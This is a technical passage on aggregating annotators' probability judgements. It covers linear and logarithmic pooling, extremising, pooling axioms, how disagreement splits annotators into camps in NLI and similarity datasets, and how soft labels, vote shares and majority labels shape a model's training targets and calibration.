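Suppose three people each say 0.7. All three averages give 0.7, but the right answer depends on what they know. If they started from even odds and each has independent evidence, each reply multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3. The combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.93. If they all relied on the same evidence, the second and third replies add nothing, so the answer stays at 0.7.

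*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example with coins. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone draws one at random. Two forecasters each see a flip come up heads, and each correctly puts the probability that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. The combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips of the coin. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

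*Extremising* means pushing an average away from 0.5, towards 0 or 1. One method multiplies the average's log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which is the same calculation as temperature scaling with T below 1. A factor of 3 turns 0.7 into 0.93, the answer for three people with independent evidence. Ranjan and Gneiting instead pass the linear pool through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) notes that the curve leaves the pool unchanged when both are 1. When both are 3, it leaves 0.5 unchanged and turns 0.7 into 0.84, almost exactly the right correction for the two-clue example. Fitting the parameters requires past forecasts with known outcomes. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) reports that forecasters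 still use this method less than the plain linear pool.

How far to extremise depends on how much information people share. Satopää and colleagues model the information about an event as a pool of small pieces of evidence, with each forecaster seeing part of the pool. They average forecasts on a scale similar to log-odds, where a probability of 0.5 becomes zero, and calculate what to multiply the average by to match the forecast of someone who had seen all the group's evidence. For two forecasters who each see 30% of the pool, their formula gives a typical factor of 2.6 if they share no evidence, 1.5 if half of each one's evidence is shared, and 1 if all of it is. In this model, a slight push away from 0.5 is more likely to help than to harm unless everyone has the same information. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast needs little extremising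 when it comes from a close-knit team and a lot when it combines very different sources.

Annotators who read the same pair of sentences have mostly the same evidence, so there is little reason to extremise their average. There is more reason to extremise for factual questions, where people may know different things.

Extremising can also move the average in the wrong direction. Moving it away from 0.5 makes sense if people started from even odds, as Satopää and colleagues assume. But if everyone knows that 90% of similar statements are true, and three people with independent evidence each say 0.7, then each has found evidence against the statement, which lowered their odds from 9:1 to 7:3. Combining all three pieces of evidence gives odds of 0.157:1, a probability of 0.14. Extremising would push the average from 0.7 towards 1, further from 0.14. If opposed groups average exactly 0.5, as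 in item B, extremising doesn't change the average.

### Axioms for pooling

Another way to choose a rule is to list properties it ought to have. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, identify sets of such properties, or axioms, that single out the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and *multiplicative pooling*, which multiplies people's probabilities without taking a root and then rescales them to sum to 1. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss these axioms, among others:

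- *Unanimity*: if everyone gives a statement the same probability, so does the pool.
- *Eventwise independence*: the pooled probability of a statement depends only on the probabilities people give to that statement.
- *Non-dictatorship*: the pool doesn't always copy one person.
- *External Bayesianity*: if everyone learns the same fact, it makes no difference whether they update their probabilities before or after pooling.

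When there are three or more possible answers, no pooling rule satisfies unanimity, eventwise independence, external Bayesianity and non-dictatorship together. Only linear pools satisfy both unanimity and eventwise independence, and a linear pool satisfies external Bayesianity only if one person has all the weight, which makes that person a dictator. For a single yes/no item, the logarithmic pool can satisfy all four.

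Elkin and Pettigrew use a weather forecast to show that the logarithmic pool can fail to preserve unanimity. Two people both give "no rain" a probability of 1/2. One gives 1/6 to heavy rain and 1/3 to light rain, and the other reverses those figures. Logarithmic pooling over the three outcomes raises "no rain" to about 0.515, but pooling over just "rain" and "no rain" leaves it at 0.5, so the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Both people would also expect the linear pool, which gives 0.25 to each kind of rain and 0.5 to "no rain", to be more accurate than the logarithmic one.

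Elkin and Pettigrew's story of Daniel and Fang, with numbers added here, illustrates how the linear pool fails external Bayesianity. The two are judging whether a horse called Sugar will win today. Daniel thinks it 90% likely that Sugar won yesterday, and 80% likely that she will win today if she did. Fang's figures are 10% and 40%. They then learn that she won yesterday. If they update first and then average, the pooled probability that she will win today is (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6. If they average first, the pooled probability is 0.5 that she won yesterday and (0.72 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.38 that she wins on both days, so updating gives 0.38 / 0.5 = 0.76. Averaging first amounts to giving Daniel nine times Fang's weight after the news. Elkin and Pettigrew find this reasonable because Daniel's prediction about yesterday was better, so they don't regard the failure as a decisive objection to linear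 pooling.

They are more concerned that linear pooling can make events dependent when everyone in the group considers them independent. For example, Bill gives a biased coin a 0.25 chance of heads and puts the chance of rain at 0.7, while Sue gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both consider the two events independent. Their linear pools are 0.425 for heads and 0.55 for rain, which multiply to 0.234, but the pooled probability of both happening is 0.2075. A group that bets on the pooled probabilities while still treating the events as independent can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The logarithmic pool avoids the problem in this example, though not in every case.

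Some of the axioms are open to doubt. Unanimity would keep the three people with independent evidence at 0.7, when they should end up at 0.93. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a similar case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident of a dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. The doctor should become more confident, but any average of the two figures is below 97%. Multiplicative pooling can go above both figures, and it gives the right answer for independent evidence if everyone started from even odds. Otherwise it counts their shared starting point several times. The logarithmic pool can undercount independent evidence. If one person has seen 20 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and another has seen 80 in 200 other tosses, the logarithmic pool of their beliefs about the coin's bias is equivalent to having seen 50 heads in 150 tosses,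 which is half their combined evidence.

The same conflict is worse when people vote yes or no on logically connected statements. According to *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, the kinds of axiom that lead to linear pooling for probabilities leave only dictatorship for these yes/no judgements.

### Mean, median and mode in fact-checking

Which average works best in practice also depends on the rating scale. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, asked online workers in the US to rate the truthfulness of 180 statements by American and Australian politicians. Ten workers rated each statement on each of three scales, with 3, 6 and 101 levels, giving 5,400 ratings. The researchers compared the mean, median and mode (the most common rating) with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers.

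The mean matched the experts best. The median did worse, and the mode tended to rate false statements as true, which the mean did not. Roitero and colleagues had expected the mean to preserve information that the median and mode lose. Suppose ten workers rate each of two statements on a six-level scale, numbered from 0 to 5. On the first statement, four choose "pants on fire" (0) and six choose "false" (1). On the second, six choose "false" and four choose "true" (5). The median and the mode are "false" for both statements, but the means are 0.6 and 2.6.

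Taking a mean assumes that the levels are equally far apart, but the step from "pants on fire" to "false" may not be as large as the step from "mostly true" to "true". Roitero and colleagues accept this objection in principle but think it matters less on the 101-level scale, where workers moved a slider between 0 and 100. Even there, 35% of ratings were multiples of 10.

The study only modestly supports averaging probabilities. Workers rated how true a statement was, not how likely it was to be true, and the researchers compared the averages by inspecting charts instead of calculating an overall error for each. The workers also agreed little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.07 and 0.13. Even the mean rarely separated neighbouring levels of the experts' six-level scale, though it separated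 their verdicts much more clearly once the researchers merged the levels into two or three.

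## What one number hides when opinions split into two camps

Items A and B from the earlier example both have a mean of 0.5, although everyone is unsure about item A and two confident groups contradict each other on item B. A standard result in probability distinguishes these cases by dividing the uncertainty about an answer into a part from each annotator's own doubt and a part from the disagreement between annotators.

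### Splitting the variance and the entropy

Suppose we pick an annotator at random, and that person answers "yes" with their own probability pᵢ. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of the answer is m(1 − m), where m is the mean probability. It splits as follows:

m(1 − m) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the within-person uncertainty. The value of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 for an annotator who says 0.5 and 0 for one who says 0 or 1. The variance of the pᵢ is the between-person disagreement, which is zero if everyone gives the same probability.

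On item B, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for every annotator. Each reply is 0.45 away from the mean, so the variance of the replies is 0.45² = 0.2025. The two add up to 0.25. Item A has the same total, but all of it is within-person.

Entropy splits in a similar way. The entropy of the mean distribution equals the annotators' average entropy plus their average KL divergence to the mean, which the linear pool minimises. This second term is also called *mutual information*, because it measures how much we would learn about the answer by finding out who gave it. The table gives entropy in bits (base-2 logarithms), so an even split has an entropy of 1.

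| Item | Mean | Variance within | Variance between | Entropy within | Entropy between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.163 | 0.073 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The total uncertainty depends only on the mean, so someone who has only the merged label can calculate it but can't tell how much of it comes from disagreement. That share also depends on how uncertainty is measured. Disagreement makes up 81% of item B's variance but 71% of its entropy.

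Machine-learning researchers use the same formulas to describe a model's uncertainty. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the probabilities are a model's range of possible values instead of different people's judgements. The average of p(1 − p) is called *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness of the outcome itself, and the variance of p is called *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes both splits and favours the variance one, partly because it gives a separate figure for each possible answer.

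These names are misleading when applied to annotators. More data can reduce ignorance, but if a population consists of two camps, asking a thousand more people leaves the variance between the camps at 0.2025. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) avoids the confusion by dividing the variance of numerical ratings into three parts: each annotator's own inconsistency, the differences between annotators, and uncertainty about the group's mean. Only the uncertainty about the mean shrinks as ratings accumulate.

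### What single votes leave out

Collecting votes instead of probabilities can lose some of this information before anyone merges the replies. Suppose each annotator votes once, saying "yes" with their own probability. On item A, a randomly chosen person says "yes" with probability 0.5. On item B, the person is equally likely to come from either camp, so the probability is also (0.05 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.5. If we draw ten people from a large population, the chance of exactly six "yes" votes is 0.205 on both items. Every other count also has the same chance on both items, so keeping all the votes instead of merging them would not help tell the items apart.

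A second vote from each person would distinguish item A from item B. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, illustrate this with coins of unknown bias. If we flip many coins twice each, and a quarter land heads-heads, a quarter tails-tails and half one of each, then almost all the coins must be fair. A mixture of biased coins with the same average would give more matching pairs. Similarly, two independent votes from one person would match 90.5% of the time on item B (0.05² + 0.95²) but only 50% of the time on item A. The proportion of people whose two votes differ is twice the within-person variance.

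More generally, Tian and colleagues show that t votes per person can reveal only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ, so one vote each reveals only the mean. With enough people, the error in the estimated spread of probabilities falls in proportion to 1/t, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate.

Repeated votes from the same person are rarely independent. People may remember what they said before, or they may always choose the answer they think more likely. Someone who is 60% sure would then say "yes" every time and appear certain.

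Lail makes the same point about numerical ratings. If each annotator rates an item once, nobody can separate real disagreement from the annotators' own inconsistency. Lail adds that predicting the next rating doesn't require separating them, because only their sum matters. That is correct if a label's only purpose is to forecast a random annotator's vote, since 0.5 is the right forecast for both A and B. But the distinction matters to anyone deciding what to do next, because clearer evidence might settle everyone's doubts about item A, while for item B it would make sense to ask each group for its reasons.

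Sliders record each person's probability directly, if people can report it well. Another option is to compare the same people's votes across several items. Suppose the camps from item B also oppose each other on many similar items. Two members of the same camp would then agree on 90.5% of those items, and two members of opposite camps on 9.5%. On items like A, any two people would agree half the time. This comparison works only if the camps keep the same members from item to item.

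### Two peaks in natural language inference

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, used sliders to test whether disagreement in NLI is noise that averaging would remove. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, and showed each pair to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The slider ran from −50 (the second sentence is definitely false given the first) to 50 (it is definitely true), but raters could not see the numbers.

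Three examples showed raters how to use the slider. If the first sentence describes a woman on a beach, raters should move the slider far to the right for "The woman is outside" and far to the left for a sentence that says she is in her living room. They should leave it in the centre for a sentence that says she has brown hair, because being on a beach has no bearing on hair colour.

The researchers removed 14 people whose ratings correlated unusually badly with other people's, and 37 who had given fewer than 15 usable judgements. They also dropped pairs with fewer than 15 remaining judgements, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each. Since people use sliders differently, the researchers rescaled each person's ratings within each batch of 20 pairs to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

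If there is one true answer and people deviate from it at random, the judgements should form a bell curve around it, wider for harder pairs. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held out ten judgements and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several. They compared how probable each model made the held-out judgements, averaging over ten random splits of the data. Testing on held-out judgements prevents the mixture from scoring better just by fitting accidental clumps.

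For most pairs, the mixture did no better than the single curve, but where the two differed, the mixture usually predicted the new judgements better. In 20% of pairs, a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight, and there were rarely more than two sizeable curves. In one such pair, the judgement depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful, and in another, on whether something must be true if a person confesses it.

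The 20% are pairs that one bell curve describes poorly, and some of them may not have two camps. Two equally weighted bell curves of the same width add up to a curve with only one peak if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. A mixture may also use an extra curve to fit a single lopsided group.

### More context did not reduce disagreement

People might disagree only because isolated sentences leave out too much, and each reader fills in different details. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with sentences from Wikipedia. They made a second version of each sentence by replacing one word with a related one, such as its opposite or a more general term, from a list of 300 word pairs. Raters judged the two words alone, the two sentences, or the new sentence given the whole original paragraph.

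People disagreed more when they were shown more context. The average variance of the rescaled ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one example, people shown just two words mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, most thought picnicking contradicted it, while a smaller group stayed neutral.

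The researchers call the experiment exploratory, because longer texts take more effort to read and could make ratings noisier. But random noise should widen a single bell curve without creating a second one. They therefore also compared the log-likelihood of held-out judgements under the mixture and under the single curve. The mixture's advantage rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, which noise doesn't easily explain. It was 0.22 for paragraphs, not significantly higher than for sentences, so the extra variance that paragraphs added could be noise.

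A later study changed the context without making people read more. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used 225 pairs from SNLI, whose first sentences are photo captions. The same five people judged each second sentence twice, first given the caption and later given the photograph. Although the photographs showed details that the captions omitted, disagreement, measured by the entropy of the five votes, fell on 63 pairs and rose on 85. The average change was too small to distinguish from zero.

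Riedler and colleagues also asked the annotators to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 when all five gave the same answer about a caption and 4.67 when they split three to two. The split items caused some extra doubt, but people on both sides were still mostly confident, which makes these items more like B than A. The annotators' written explanations show that votes can hide other differences too. The researchers compared 850 sets of before-and-after explanations from pairs where disagreement had changed in amount or composition. In 157 of them, the annotator kept the same label but gave a different reason for it.

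### Fewer camps in sentence similarity

Second peaks are less common in another language task. *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings of how close pairs of Chinese sentences are in meaning, from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (equivalent).

The USTS dataset has about 15,000 sentence pairs, many chosen because they seemed likely to cause disagreement. Four professional annotators rated every pair. If the standard deviation of their ratings was above 0.5, fifteen more people rated the pair, which gave 6,051 contentious pairs with 19 ratings each.

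On 2,000 of the contentious pairs, a mixture of bell curves fitted the ratings better than a single curve 83% of the time, but only 11.3% had a second curve with at least a fifth of the weight. In most of the other pairs, the extra curves probably fitted a few stray ratings. Wang and colleagues decided to represent every pair by a single bell curve, which keeps the mean and the spread but not a second peak.

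The way Wang and colleagues chose the contentious pairs also exaggerated the disagreement at first. The standard deviation averaged 0.76 among the first four annotators but only 0.42 among the next fifteen. Some pairs had qualified because their first four annotators differed by chance. A few annotators can therefore make an item look more divisive than it is. In their data, the mean and spread of contentious pairs settled only after about 15 ratings.

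### No detectable camps in ProbCOPA

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) found no item on which opinions split into two camps. The researchers built a dataset called ProbCOPA to compare people's probability judgements with those of language models. Each of its 210 items describes an everyday situation and a possible effect, such as a drought followed by crops dying. The items come from COPA, an older test where the task is to pick the more plausible of two alternatives. ProbCOPA presents each alternative separately, and the task is to judge how likely it is.

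Between 25 and 30 people rated each item on a slider from 0 to 100. A guide beside the slider labelled 0 as "absolutely no chance", 50 as an even chance and 100 as certain. Participants first practised on five examples with feedback, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed more than one attention check. Unlike Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, they didn't rescale the ratings, because they argue that someone who never goes above 95 may consider nothing certain.

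Kamath and colleagues then applied Silverman's test, which measures how much one must smooth the replies before only one peak remains. The test rejects a single peak if an item needs more smoothing than chance would explain. At the usual 5% significance level, it didn't reject a single peak for any of the 210 items. The ratings were also reproducible. When 30 new people judged a sample of 30 items, the correlation between the old and new mean ratings was 0.98.

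The researchers also found no item on which people closely agreed that the likelihood was medium. People often agreed closely that an effect was very likely or very unlikely, but when the median rating was near the middle, the individual ratings were widely spread. For questions like these, item A, where everyone says 0.5, and item B, with its two extreme camps, both seem unrealistic. On a typical item with a mean near the middle, the ratings form one broad hump, and individuals are unsure as well as disagreeing with each other.

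### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Question | Ratings per item | Scale | Sign of two camps | Items showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlick and Kwiatkowski | Is the second sentence true, given the first? | about 39 | slider, rescaled for each person | second curve with weight above 0.2 | 20% of 496 |
| Wang and colleagues | How similar are the sentences? | 19 | 0 to 5 | second curve with weight of at least 0.2 | 11.3% of 2,000 contentious pairs |
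| Kamath and colleagues | How likely is this effect? | 25 to 30 | 0 to 100, not rescaled | Silverman's test rejects one peak | none of 210 |

The questions probably explain part of the difference. In ProbCOPA, the meaning of the sentences is usually clear and only the outcome is uncertain. NLI pairs often contain words or references that people can interpret in two ways. Kamath and colleagues conclude that sharp splits may not arise if researchers choose suitable items.

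The instructions may also make raters appear to split into two camps. In Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study, the centre of the slider meant that the first sentence gave no grounds for a judgement, but in ProbCOPA it meant an even chance. If the second sentence is likely but doesn't follow from the first, one rater might leave the slider in the centre because nothing settles the matter, while another moves it to the right because the sentence is probably true. They would look like two camps even if they held the same belief. Kamath and colleagues plotted the raw ratings from both studies. Hardly any of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's ratings fell between the centre and either end, whereas many of ProbCOPA's did. This suggests that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters treated the slider more like a choice of three labels. The pattern appears in the raw ratings, so rescaling can't have caused it.

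Rescaling could still have changed the number of items with a second peak. Suppose two people both set the slider to 40, and each person's ratings have a standard deviation of 40. If one person's mean rating is 0 and the other's is 20, their rescaled ratings are 1 and 0.5. Rescaling can therefore separate identical ratings or bring different ones closer together. It isn't clear whether it raised or lowered the figure of 20%.

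Small samples also make a minority camp hard to tell apart from a few outliers. A camp that makes up a fifth of the population would have about eight members in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study, five or six in ProbCOPA and four in USTS.

Silverman's test makes this problem worse because it too rarely rejects the hypothesis that a distribution has one peak. In simulations of distributions with one peak, *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (2016) found that the test almost never rejected, even at a significance level where it should have done so 10% of the time. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) warns that the unadjusted test can therefore miss real second peaks. ProbCOPA's result is consistent with this, because a test that wrongly rejected 5% of items with one peak should have flagged about ten of the 210 by chance, but Silverman's test flagged none. The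 study is therefore good evidence against stark splits like item B, which should be obvious with 28 ratings, but weak evidence against small second camps.

Finally, the tests measure different things. Lopsided ratings bunched near one end of the scale have a single peak, so they would pass Silverman's test for one peak, but a mixture model might need two bell curves to fit them. Both teams have published their ratings, so running both tests on both datasets could show how much of the gap comes from the method.

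### Why camps form and whether to merge them

The right way to combine two camps' judgements depends on why they disagree. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes per pair. They found ten causes of disagreement in three groups: unclear meaning, gaps in the instructions and annotators' habits. In their first round, they identified a cause for 389 pairs. The most common was an inference that was likely but not certain, which was the only cause for 29% of the pairs. The meaning of a word accounted for 17%, and doubt about whether the two sentences referred to the same thing accounted for 12%. In another 12%, some annotators overlooked a small detail that the second sentence added.

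Jiang and de Marneffe point out that the same vote share can come from people who share one probability or from people who are each sure of their answer but read the text differently. In one pair, someone calls a thing absurd and Sir James nods. Asked whether Sir James thinks it absurd, 63 of 100 people chose entailment and 35 chose neutral. They may all have thought it likely but not certain, and still chosen different labels. Another pair describes a stadium that squeezes in about 40,000 people. Three of five annotators accepted that it "doesn't hold many people" and two called this a contradiction, depending on what they counted as many. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest using sliders or written explanations to tell these cases apart.

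If the camps have read the question differently, the average of their replies is not a meaningful answer to either reading. It makes more sense to combine the replies within each reading, or to reword the question so that only one reading is possible. But Pavlick and Kwiatkowski object that strict rules about meaning would make the task less natural, when the aim is to learn how people ordinarily understand language.

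Camps can also form because some people know more than others, as with the capital of Pennsylvania. That question has one correct answer, and an equal-weight average pulls the label towards the people who don't know it. The dataset's makers should try to identify the informed group, for example by consulting experts or fitting reliability models to many items. If they can't, the surprisingly popular method may help.

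When people differ in their values, there may be no correct answer for the average to approach. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of two people who consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. Neither has made a mistake by their own standard. Each camp's share of the vote depends on who took part, so it describes public opinion only if the annotators resemble the public. Recruiting more annotators from an unrepresentative pool doesn't correct the bias.

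Errors are the best reason to merge ratings. If people make occasional mistakes, a majority vote usually removes them, and an average dilutes them. But if several people misunderstand which end of the slider means "true", they will create a false camp at the wrong end, and the mean will move towards it. Those replies should be corrected or left out. A common precaution is to remove people whose ratings correlate badly with everyone else's, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski did, but this can also remove people who consistently hold a minority view.

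Repeated judgements can help separate mistakes from firm disagreements. Chew and colleagues analysed VariErr NLI, in which four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained their choices. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense, without being told whose it was. On ambiguous pairs, the odds that an annotator departed from the consensus were about nine times as high as on other pairs, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own answers were about a third lower. If carelessness had caused the disagreement, annotators should have rejected more of their own answers on the ambiguous pairs.

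Certain annotators were also more likely to accept each other's reasoning, after allowing for how strict each person was and how difficult the items were. Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in this dataset comes largely from stable differences between people, and that keeping a distribution of labels may suit it better than a consensus. But four people are too few to tell us much about annotators in general, and the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous pairs, so the ninefold figure is partly a result of how they chose those pairs.

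Even a stable camp may be wrong. Chew and colleagues note that two people might regularly agree because they learned from the same examples, or because both rely on a shortcut such as counting the words that two sentences share. One camp might also consist of experts and the other of novices. The votes would look the same in these cases as when both camps have reasonable interpretations, so telling the cases apart requires other information, such as the annotators' training, their explanations or a known answer.

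## What each kind of label rewards a model for saying

Training moves a model towards the output with the lowest expected loss, and that output depends on how the dataset's makers combined the replies. Suppose 60% of a large population give a statement a probability of 0.6 and the other 40% give it 0.05, the same split as on item C. The best output for items like this ranges from 0.38 to 0.98 depending on how the replies are combined, assuming that people asked to vote choose the answer they think more likely.

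| Label | Best output for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Mean probability judgement | 0.38 |
| Vote share | 0.60 |
| Majority vote of 5 annotators | 0.68 |
| Majority vote of 101 annotators | 0.98 |

### Mean judgements and vote shares

If a yes/no item has the soft label p and the model outputs q, the cross-entropy is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest when q equals p. Squared error, (q − p)², is also lowest when q equals p.

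A model also has to give the same output to items it cannot tell apart. Suppose three such items have labels of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.5, so the average cross-entropy of any output q is −0.5 ln q − 0.5 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at 0.5. Squared error is also lowest at 0.5. The best single output is therefore the mean judgement for items of that kind if the labels are averaged probability judgements, or the fraction of people who would vote "yes" if the labels are vote shares.

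*Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) restates a result of Savage and Gneiting that, under mild conditions, the best output is always the mean if and only if the loss is a *Bregman divergence*. Such a loss measures the gap between a convex curve and its tangent. The curve t² gives squared error, and t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t) gives the KL divergence.

Other losses have different best outputs, just as they correspond to different averages of people's probabilities. Average absolute error is lowest at the median label, which is 1 if the labels are single votes and 60% of them are "yes". The average reversed KL divergence, from the model to the label, is lowest at the logarithmic pool. Singh and colleagues state that for a label of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the reversed divergence is lowest at (1, 0, 0). This is wrong for a model that can output any distribution,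 because the reversed divergence is 0.51 at (1, 0, 0) and 0 at the label itself.

Cross-entropy and squared error are minimised by the same output but penalise errors differently. Suppose the label is 0.05, and one model outputs 0.001 while another outputs 0.15. The first has the lower squared error (0.0024 compared with 0.01), but the second has the lower KL divergence (0.05 compared with 0.15), because the first gives "yes" almost no probability. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that such losses can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and lead to different estimates when data are limited.

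### Majority labels

A majority label is always 0 or 1. A model's best output is the average label over items of the same kind, which is the probability that most annotators say "yes". If each annotator independently says "yes" with probability 0.6, the probability of a "yes" majority is 0.68 with five annotators, 0.75 with eleven and 0.98 with 101. Adding annotators makes the target more extreme even though opinion in the population is unchanged.

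An output of 0.98 is a good forecast of whether a majority of 101 people will vote "yes", but it greatly overstates the share of people who would say "yes". It is a justified estimate of the truth if Condorcet's assumptions hold, but not if the annotators share a misconception.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out how the kind of label affects logistic regression, which computes the log-odds of "yes" as a weighted sum of an item's features. They assume that annotators' votes follow such a model and that the features have a suitable distribution, such as a bell curve. Given enough items, training on all the votes recovers the true weights. Training on the majority vote of m annotators keeps the weights in the right proportions but multiplies them all by a factor that grows like √m, so quadrupling the number of annotators roughly doubles the model's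 log-odds.

The square root appears because a vote share typically varies by about 1/√m from one group of m annotators to another. The majority is in doubt only on items where the probability of a "yes" vote is within about 1/√m of 0.5. On other items, nearly every group would produce the same majority label, so the label carries little information about how close opinion was. Majority labels therefore also give a less precise estimate of the boundary between "yes" and "no" than the full set of votes.

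Cheng and colleagues found that majority labels have an advantage when the model's assumptions about how annotators vote are wrong. Collecting more votes per item then eventually stops improving the boundary learned from all the votes, while the boundary learned from majority labels keeps getting more precise. But in their tests on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 votes per photograph, training on all the votes gave better classification and calibration than training on majority labels.

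Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, conclude that separate labels are preferable to merged ones when annotators are few or often wrong. Cheng and colleagues find, by contrast, that the advantage of separate labels shrinks when most items are close to a coin toss. The two papers model annotators' errors differently, so their results don't directly conflict, but neither supports a general rule that one method is better when labels are noisier.

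### Training on every reply or on the average

Instead of merging the replies, a program could train the model on each one separately. For a model that outputs one probability, the average gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model, is the same as when training on the average of the replies. Cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ ln qₖ, is linear in the label because each pₖ appears only as a multiplier, so the average loss over the annotators equals the loss on their average label. This is also why the linear pool minimises the average loss.

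The slope of the loss with respect to the score for answer k is qₖ − pₖ, where qₖ is the model's probability for that answer and pₖ is the label's. Suppose the model outputs 0.7 for "yes" on item B, where five people say 0.05 and five say 0.95. The slopes for "yes" are 0.65 for the first five people and −0.25 for the others, with a mean of 0.2. Training on the averaged label of 0.5 gives the same slope, 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Item A, where everyone says 0.5, also gives 0.2 when the model outputs 0.7.

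Although squared error isn't linear in the label, training on separate replies gives the same average gradient as training on their mean. It only adds the variance of the replies to the loss, and that variance doesn't depend on the model's output.

A model that outputs one probability therefore loses nothing further from averaging, because a single probability already cannot distinguish item A from item B. This depends on giving every reply on an item equal weight, and on weighting the items the same way whether the model is trained on averages or on separate replies. If one item has 100 replies and another has five, training on each reply separately gives the first item 20 times as much influence. The argument does not apply to majority labels, because they round the replies before training.

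Training on one vote at a time makes the individual steps noisier. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh show that it adds 1 − Σ pₖ² to the expected squared length of the gradient with respect to the scores. This term is 0 if the annotators are unanimous, 0.48 for a 60/40 split and 0.5 for an even one. They tested both methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories with about 50 votes each. The methods did about equally well when they used all the votes.

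### Why trained networks miss the best output

These derivations assume that the model can produce any output for any kind of item. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example where it can't. Each item has one measurement, spread evenly between −3 and 1 for "no" items and between −1 and 3 for "yes" items, and the two answers are equally common. The correct probability of "yes" is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so it outputs about 0.8 for measurements just below 1, where the correct probability is still 0.5. An output of 0.5 for every item would be calibrated but have a higher loss.

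Błasiok and colleagues also identify when minimising such a loss does produce calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs can lower its expected loss. For example, if a model outputs 0.9 for a group of items and 70% of their labels are "yes", replacing 0.9 with 0.7 reduces the cross-entropy from 0.76 to 0.61. A large neural network can usually learn corrections like this, so few should remain once it is well trained. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applies a similar result to language models.

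This kind of calibration is relative to the labels. If the labels are majority votes, the majority says "yes" on 98% of the items to which a calibrated model gives 0.98. The result also concerns the loss on new items, whereas training reduces the loss on items the model has already seen. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that earlier image classifiers were poorly calibrated because they memorised small datasets, which made the two losses very different. They expect a smaller gap in models trained on huge datasets.

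Hard labels make memorisation especially harmful to a model's probabilities. If 68% of the labels in a group of items are "yes", the best single output for the group is 0.68. But a network that can recognise each training item can instead output nearly 1 for every "yes" and nearly 0 for every "no". Softmax never reaches 1, so the network can always lower its loss by making its scores more extreme. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is lowest at log-odds of 0.41, even if the network has memorised the item.

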